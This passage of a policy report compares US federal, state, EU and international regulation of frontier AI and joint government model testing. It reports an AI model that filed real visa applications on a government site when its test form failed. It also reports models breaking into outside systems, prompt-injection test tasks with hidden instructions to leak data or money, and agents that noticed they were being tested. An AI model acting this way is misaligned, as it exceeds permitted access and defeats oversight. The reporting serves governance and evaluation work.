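Five days after the lunch, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

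Its first case arrived within days. Anthropic disclosed that when a practice copy of a government form failed to load during testing, a model went to the real form on a State Department website instead. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", though no federal statute sets a penalty for it.

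The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It has 120 days from that date, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civil and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

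Michael has the most concrete assignment, which is to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and similar problems. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, reports that the task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If confirmed, that would be a sensible trade, because a company that expects to be punished for reporting has a reason to report less.

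### Can the companies police themselves?

Trump defends the voluntary approach by arguing that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. A stronger argument, which also applies to Britain's AISI, is that a voluntary system can adapt quickly and that companies show more to a partner than to an enforcer. Officials wrote the June framework in two months, while the AI Act took three years. Anthropic itself reported the visa episode to the government, which is some evidence that companies will come forward. But Anthropic has campaigned for stricter rules, so its conduct is weak evidence of what a more reluctant company would do.

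Evidence against self-policing appeared on the day of the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The accord's outside auditors and board committees are meant for such cases, but a company that fails to appoint them faces no penalty. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blames competition. He told NPR that developers race one another while the public bears the harm, and that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

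Other critics doubt that the system is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says it amounts to "soft compliance" because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. In late June, for instance, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher rules than Thierer does, also objects to the framework's secrecy, arguing that rules for protecting the public cannot work if only the companies have read them.

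Ji and Thierer seem to be right about the largest developers. The federal government can probably get what it wants from any one of them in an emergency. But it lacks a set of duties that a company can read in advance and that a later administration would have to enforce.

### The state laws

Three states have written duties for frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

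A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must follow its framework and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn about serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

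SB 53 does not require state approval for a release, and the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, much as under the EU's Code of Practice. It is clearer than the AI Act about whether it applies before release, a question still disputed in Brussels. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, so SB 53 covers some of that period.

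New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration for large frontier developers has already opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

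Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The September accord also asks its signers for outside audits, but the Illinois audits will be legally required.

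A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so these laws are more likely to work through the information they make public and through courts, where a company's published promises can be used as evidence against it. States can also use older laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

### Congress and the dispute over state law

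The companies, whose positions 高 sets out, disagree about whether Congress should override the state laws. OpenAI wants one national standard and argues that a patchwork of state rules uses up resources that should go into safety. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, has proposed encouraging California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, then asking Congress to adopt the result for the whole country. Anthropic wants mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, and opposes overriding the states unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google favours an independent body, funded by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary audits. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic could both accept a federal version of the three state laws. The main dispute is over what happens if Congress overrides the states without passing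 one.

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 is milder because it would replace the state laws with federal rules. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork has some merit for AI law in general, since states have passed very different rules on chatbots and automated decisions. It is weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws that cover them overlap so much that one well-run safety programme could satisfy most of their requirements.

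Other pending bills would create federal duties. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would go further by forbidding developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

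Both bills face obstacles. Trump wants Congress to remove state rules but opposes new federal safety legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technology had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the Congress elected in November's midterms takes office, will lapse and must be reintroduced. The New York and Illinois laws will be in force by then.

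## How different are the two sets of rules in practice?

The rules differ most for a model that is powerful but not among the largest. All of the AI Act's duties for systemic risk apply to its developer, while no American law requires even a safety report. The gap is narrower for the largest models, because US state laws apply to them and resemble the EU's Code of Practice. Possible fines differ greatly in both cases.

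### One model under both systems

Suppose an American company with $50 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses to process a given token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying active parameters by tokens and by six, because each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training process corrects the model.

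6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just under half of California's 10^26.

| | European Union | US federal government | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the strictest rules cover the model? | Yes, because of its compute | Only if its cyber abilities pass the classified threshold, and the rules are voluntary | No |
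| Early access for officials | No automatic preview, but the AI Office can demand access for an evaluation | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, if the company follows the Code | None required by law | None |
| Publication | A summary of the training content | None | None for this model |
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion | None | None for this model |

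The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the European threshold. If it follows the Code, it must also give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on the model by the day of release. Those documents go to the regulator, so the public may learn less about the model's dangers than about its training data.

If the company had also trained a larger model, above 10^26, SB 53 would require it to publish a safety framework for its larger models, but would still not require a release report for this model. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 also apply to large frontier developers, so a company whose biggest model was this one would probably not be subject to them either.

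American officials might nevertheless see the model before European officials do, because the June 2026 order does not use compute as a criterion and a model of this size could qualify for early access.

The EU's maximum fine for this company is $1.5 billion, which is 3% of its worldwide turnover. Even against a developer its law covers, California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations at $1 million each to reach the same sum. New York would have to prove about 500 repeat violations at $3 million each.

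### How the laws count later training

Developers now do much of their work after pre-training, so it matters which computation a law counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, which under Recital 111 includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

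If the company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as it did for pre-training, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still short of California's threshold. Neither law counts the compute the model later uses to answer customers, although a model that can "think" for longer often solves harder problems.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in this case. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its own documents would use a tiny fraction of that.

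### Do compute thresholds still catch frontier models?

The invented model may be about as large as some real frontier models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This count includes post-training, according to a clarification cited by LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26, since Kaplan wrote only about "most" of the releases.

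This weakens California's threshold as a test of individual models. It works better as a test of companies, because a single training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law doesn't require a release report for each model below the threshold, even if that model is more capable than an older one above it. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but a more secretive company could choose not to.

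The European threshold covers more models because it is set at 10^25 operations rather than 10^26. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 12 developers have probably trained models above the European threshold.

David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, thinks 10^25 is too low. In October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill that used this threshold. He said Anthropic had written the bill and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a long way off, since only 12 developers are above the threshold, but he is right that it will cover more companies over time. As computing gets cheaper, more startups will be able to afford 10^25 operations. Better algorithms also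 let developers build dangerous models with less compute, so a fixed threshold can catch too many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold to exempt startups from most duties, which would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

The EU can correct its threshold more easily than California can, because the Commission can change the number by delegated act and designate smaller models. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

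Kaplan discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations ignores. But it would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their coding and scientific problem-solving. It seems sensible to keep compute as an early warning and use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which duties apply.

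### Virkkunen's case that the differences are small

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued in September 2026 that Europe and America arrive at similar protections. Stan reports that she told Axios the differences were "not so big" in practice. Europe regulates in advance, she argued, while American rules often come through court cases, and she pointed to hundreds of state-level rules. She spoke at a G20 meeting where the United States was promoting its Carolina Principles against new AI rules, so she had a reason to make European law sound ordinary.

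The state laws offer good evidence for her view. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government the means to check their claims. The Code of Practice takes much the same approach. The approach also has support from both US parties. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted nine similar state bills, including those of California and New York. Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and one had sponsors from both parties. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), even the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point.

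California may also adopt rules closer to Europe's, or stricter ones. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during and after training, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The Commission has no such explicit power, and lawyers dispute how far it can intervene before a model reaches the market. But California's proposals are only recommendations, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

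Virkkunen's argument about courts is weaker. Stan contrasts it with Meta's $12.19 billion settlement with 51 attorneys general in August 2026, in which Meta agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. American litigation can produce detailed rules and payments larger than many European fines. But this case concerned social media that teenagers had already used for years. A lawsuit over a model that helped someone release a pathogen could compensate victims and frighten other developers, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the closest example in frontier AI, began four months after the event.

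Who enforces the rules also matters. In Europe, a frontier developer answers mainly to the AI Office. In the United States, it might deal with California's attorney general, a federal agency and a private plaintiff, each with different powers and priorities. Having several enforcers can help when one is reluctant to act, and a lawsuit may force a developer to make internal documents public. But no American authority is responsible for asking every frontier developer the same questions.

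American duties are also easier to withdraw than European ones. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and Congress could override all three state laws with one statute. A settlement usually binds only the company that signs it. The German Marshall Fund notes that Trump's order against state AI laws may discourage new ones even if courts reject it. European duties can change too, as the July amendment showed, but Parliament and the member governments must agree.

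Virkkunen is therefore mostly right about what the largest developers have to document. She is too optimistic that someone will check those documents before an accident and that the duty to write them will still exist after the next election.

### Why the same words lead to different rules

American and European officials both talk about safety, risk and accountability. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) argues that the two groups mean different things by these words, which is one explanation for their different rules.

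Guo and Zhang collected official policy texts from the EU, the United States and China, covering 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 terms through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For each pair, they calculated a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also mapped the terms as a network and identified which had the most connections and which were linked to other well-connected terms.

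In the European texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was associated with "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as infrastructure to keep stable. In their view, technical adjustments alone cannot align such different systems.

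They acknowledge that policy texts may not match what officials do. The American data are also thin. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts, which include the Biden order that Trump has since revoked, against 154 times in the European ones. "Robustness" appears in 15 American windows. If the window moved one term at a time, a single use of the word would produce all 15, so the main finding about American "safety" may rest on one or two passages.

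The theory also fits frontier models less well than other AI. The most influential terms in the European network include "conformity assessment" and "notified body", an organisation that checks products before sale. Both terms come from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, whereas frontier developers assess their own models, much as they do in California.

Still, institutions seem a better explanation than public opinion. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026) reports that Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in policing and the military and found that Germans and Americans had broadly similar views. These results are weak evidence of what people think of frontier AI law, but they do count against the idea that Europeans are simply more afraid of AI.

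### Does the strictest rule apply everywhere anyway?

Different laws would matter less if companies followed the strictest one everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". It happens when the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate version for Europe would cost more than applying the EU's rule to all customers. For example, a manufacturer may remove a chemical banned in Europe from all its products to keep a single production line.

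Some of the AI Act's duties should spread in this way. A company that tests a model for Europe has also tested the model it sells in Texas. Better protection against theft of a model's weights also helps everyone. American companies would find it hard to leave Europe, where their chatbots receive more than 95% of chatbot traffic, according to figures that Nagrath cites.

Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. A company can send its safety report only to the AI Office, or release a model in the United States first. The signatures on the Code are not evidence of a Brussels effect either, since most signatories had already made similar promises.

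The University of Turku analysis states that the EU's rules prompt multinational companies to adopt its standards, but it gives no example from frontier AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center summarises the views of two sceptics. Joseph Dunne of George Washington University said that the Act's designers had hoped to repeat the Brussels effect, but that it was unlikely this time. Jungherr joked that the effect had always been "Brussels fan fiction". These are opinions too. A case in which a developer added a test or delayed a release worldwide only because of the Act would be better evidence.

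The EU's effect on American legislation also looks weak, since states seem to be copying California more. Ziosi traces the "trust but verify" approach to an earlier California report on frontier AI, and writes that SB 53 then inspired the laws in New York and Illinois.

### Who pays for European rules?

Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Nagrath argues that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of the models and many of the high-risk systems that Europeans use. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, seven are American and one is European. Chinese companies sell much less AI in Europe, so they can spend more of their money on catching up.

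Nagrath also objects to fines based on worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, while its AI business was earning about $13 billion a year. The Act's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. Nagrath instead uses the Act's top rate of 7%, which is for banned practices such as social scoring and would mean a fine of up to $19.7 billion. The objection still holds at the 3% rate, because the fine could be around two-thirds of Microsoft's annual AI revenue.

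The Commission usually replies to American complaints about its digital rules by saying that the rules apply to every company that sells in the EU, whatever its nationality. The one European developer above the threshold has the same duties, and a Chinese developer would too if it sold a comparable model there. EU competition and data protection laws also base maximum fines on worldwide turnover. If the limit depended only on revenue from the product, a very large company could treat the fine as a minor expense. Virkkunen's point about courts also supports the Commission's position, since American companies can face very large legal bills at home. Meta's settlement was larger than the maximum fine for Microsoft in this example.

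Europeans have the better argument about discrimination, but Nagrath is right that American companies will pay most of the costs. How much this will slow them down is a separate question. There have been no fines so far, so the main cost is compliance work, some of which the companies would do anyway. If the invented company hired 100 extra people for this work at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year, or 0.1% of its revenue.

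## Where do the governments coordinate, and what has it produced?

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom coordinate best on how to test AI models. They have also agreed on several sets of principles, but none of their shared forums can impose a duty on a developer or settle a dispute about the AI Act. Their one treaty on AI had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

### The Trade and Technology Council

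The EU–US Trade and Technology Council had only two members, so it was the obvious place to discuss differences between their AI rules. President Biden and Commission President von der Leyen set it up in June 2021, after years of disputes over tariffs and digital taxes. American cabinet members and European commissioners met there roughly twice a year. They could compare plans but not change laws, and neither Congress nor the European Parliament had a seat.

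On AI, the Council produced a joint roadmap on risk management in December 2022 and later a shared glossary, which officials need when they mean different things by "safety". The glossary did not make EU and US laws more similar, and the AI Act went through the European Parliament separately. At the Council's sixth ministerial meeting, in April 2024, the two sides also announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute.

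Ministers did not meet again in Trump's first year back in office. The two sides instead dealt with their technology disputes in trade talks, which led to a trade framework in August 2025.

### The G7's voluntary reports

The G7 brings together the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the EU also takes part. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced 11 principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI.

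The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025. The questionnaire covers how companies identify risks, protect their models and label AI-generated content, among other things, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations responded in the first year, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These answers are public, whereas the safety reports that developers send to the AI Office are mostly confidential. Every company answers the same questions, so readers can also compare the answers. But the OECD does not verify them, and a company that ignores the questionnaire or breaks the code faces no penalty. The process has made developers somewhat more open, but there is little sign that it has otherwise changed what they do.

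### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain started a series of AI summits in 2023 with a meeting at Bletchley Park. Governments can endorse statements at these summits, but the statements are not legally binding.

| Summit | Endorsed the main statement | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
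| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two summits focused on dangerous capabilities and produced new institutions. At Bletchley, governments including China's acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and commissioned a scientific report on the risks. Britain launched its testing institute at the same time. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments agreed that their new institutes should work together.

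France widened the Paris summit's agenda to give more attention to jobs, public benefit and the environment. Vice President JD Vance attacked the earlier focus on safety in his speech. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, as quoted by the German Marshall Fund. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also complained about the costs that EU digital rules impose on American companies and said Washington would not accept foreign governments tightening control over those companies.

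The American delegation did not give a detailed reason for refusing to sign the closing statement, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Vance's speech made its general objection fairly clear. Britain also did not sign, but for different reasons. A government spokesperson said the statement was not clear enough about global governance in practice and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected that London mainly wanted to please Trump, which the government denied. The government's explanation is at least consistent with its decision, three days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

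All three governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but this did little to reconcile them. The declaration was voluntary and dealt largely with access to AI, skills and economic growth. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States resumed its support because the summits had moved away from the subject on which Washington and Brussels disagreed.

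### What the G20 agreed in North Carolina

The G20 includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, as well as China and Russia. When the United States hosted the group's innovation ministers at Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September 2026, it pressed them to take a "hands-off approach" to AI regulation (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). Stan reported that the Carolina Principles, which Kratsios launched there, urged governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

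The G20 ministers adopted a milder text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under it, governments should apply existing laws where they can and write new ones only for problems those laws cannot adequately handle. The Principles do not forbid new regulators. Governments should also consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late, and offer regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where a company can try out a product with some rules relaxed. The AI Act already requires member states to set up sandboxes.

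The ministers reached consensus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), but only on Principles that each government could read its own way. The Commission can argue that the risks of general-purpose models are the kind of new problem that older laws miss. Kratsios said that adopting the Principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators, as Gökkoyun reported in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026). American officials can therefore cite the Principles against new European rules, but the EU is not obliged to drop existing ones.

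One line of the wider ministerial statement, in which the G20 encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", may prove more useful. Research on how to measure what a model can do is one of the few kinds of AI safety work that the Trump administration promotes abroad.

### The treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and others followed.

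Signing the convention only shows that a government intends to join. The convention takes effect three months after five parties ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and it did not have five ratifications by the end of 2025. American ratification looks especially unlikely. The Biden administration signed the convention four months before leaving office, and a treaty normally needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

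Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. It commits governments to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to giving people a remedy when AI violates their rights. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Each government decides whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them by other means. The EU intends to implement the convention through the AI Act, so little would change for European developers. An American administration could argue that voluntary commitments were enough.

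### The network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the government bodies that test models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network was using its present name and the United Kingdom was coordinating it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

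Replacing "safety" with "measurement" in the network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in, even though much of the work was the same. The German Marshall Fund notes that in March 2025, NIST had told scientists who worked with it to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them.

The members cannot bind anyone, but they can agree on methods. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose a suitable test, draw out a model's full abilities and keep the records another tester would need. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it builds on earlier guidance from NIST. American technical work therefore still influences what the other members do.

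Without such guidance, one institute might give a model ten attempts at a hacking exercise while another gives it one, and they may report very different success rates for the same model. A developer could then show each government the more flattering result.

### Inside the largest joint test

The Network has published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a small pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The second, in February 2025, examined how well tests work across languages and also covered cybersecurity. The third and largest, in July 2025, tested AI agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking.

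*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first part, which Singapore led. The institutes prepared 156 tasks and translated them from English into eight languages, including French, Hindi and Kiswahili. They gave each task to two agents, one running on a large closed model and the other on a smaller model with downloadable weights. The agents' software tools were simulated, so a mistake would not harm anyone.

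In some tasks, the user asked for help with something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent had to do the job and ignore the instruction. Other innocent requests were easy to carry out carelessly, such as a request to post several tweets, one of which contained a password.

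Human speakers of each language marked the results. Two other models also marked them so that the institutes could test whether AI can replace human markers.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. A failed task was not necessarily a harmful one, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in the carelessly worded tasks, if it could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Their results are a poor guide to how dangerous agents are, and they state that measuring this was not their main aim.

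The findings about AI markers are more useful. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the two models disagreed with the human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because the models were too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI markers classified the request as innocent. This is bad news for a small regulator like the AI Office, which would save a lot of work if it could leave the marking to a model.

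Some agents also seemed to realise they were being tested. One invented an identity for a social security application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English and recommend more realistic tasks and tools.

For the hacking part, AISI, the AI Office and the Australian institute ran two open-source models on two public sets of exercises. They started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit led to almost no extra successes. More randomness in the models' answers made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. The testers also found bugs in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low.

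Here, European and British officials learned what could make them reach different conclusions about the same model. But they used models that anyone could download, so they did not face the harder problem of getting early access to a company's new model.

### Who actually ran the tests

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each of the ten members did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. There is no record of Kenya, or of Canada, a far richer country, running a model in any of the exercises.

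If allies ever disagree about a dangerous model, the AI Office could check another government's result because it ran the hacking tests itself. A member that has only translated and marked tasks would first have to learn to run such tests, or else rely on someone else's results.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and nobody has documented why. The exercise took place weeks after the Trump administration had renamed and redirected the US institute, so disorganisation is as plausible an explanation as a political decision. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later exercise. The Network has gone more than a year without publishing another joint test, and agents have become far more capable in that time.

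### Britain's closer link with Washington

Under their own 2024 agreement, AISI and its American counterpart, now CAISI, test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Their joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models later that year resulted from that agreement.

The partnership continued after the change of president. In September 2025, UK AISI wrote that it and CAISI had been working with both companies to find weaknesses, and that the companies had given it details of their safeguards and tools that were not public. OpenAI reported at the time that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. None of the political forums has produced a result this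 concrete. Microsoft has since made agreements with both institutes, which it announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

CAISI and the AI Office do not seem to have a comparable agreement. Their main link is the Network, now that the Trade and Technology Council has lapsed. Their roles make a closer link difficult, since the AI Office can fine American companies and CAISI is supposed to shield them from foreign rules. The AI Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information only with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, and CAISI is not a regulator. AISI is an easier partner for CAISI because it cannot fine anyone.

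### A shared account of the science

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the writing team, and about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations have nominated experts to advise it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence and leaves policy to governments, so officials who disagree about regulation can still use it.

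The United States reportedly did not endorse the second edition, although it had supported the first. American scientists still contributed. The lack of US endorsement makes the report less useful in an argument with Washington, because a European official can no longer say that both governments have accepted its findings.

### Does technical cooperation survive political disputes?

There is good evidence that technical cooperation can survive political disputes. At the Paris AI summit, the United States attacked European regulation and refused to sign the joint statement. It also removed "safety" from its institute's name, yet it stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes and kept testing models with Britain. Technical staff can keep working together during such disputes because their work needs no new law or public statement, and because their governments all want to know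 what the models can do.

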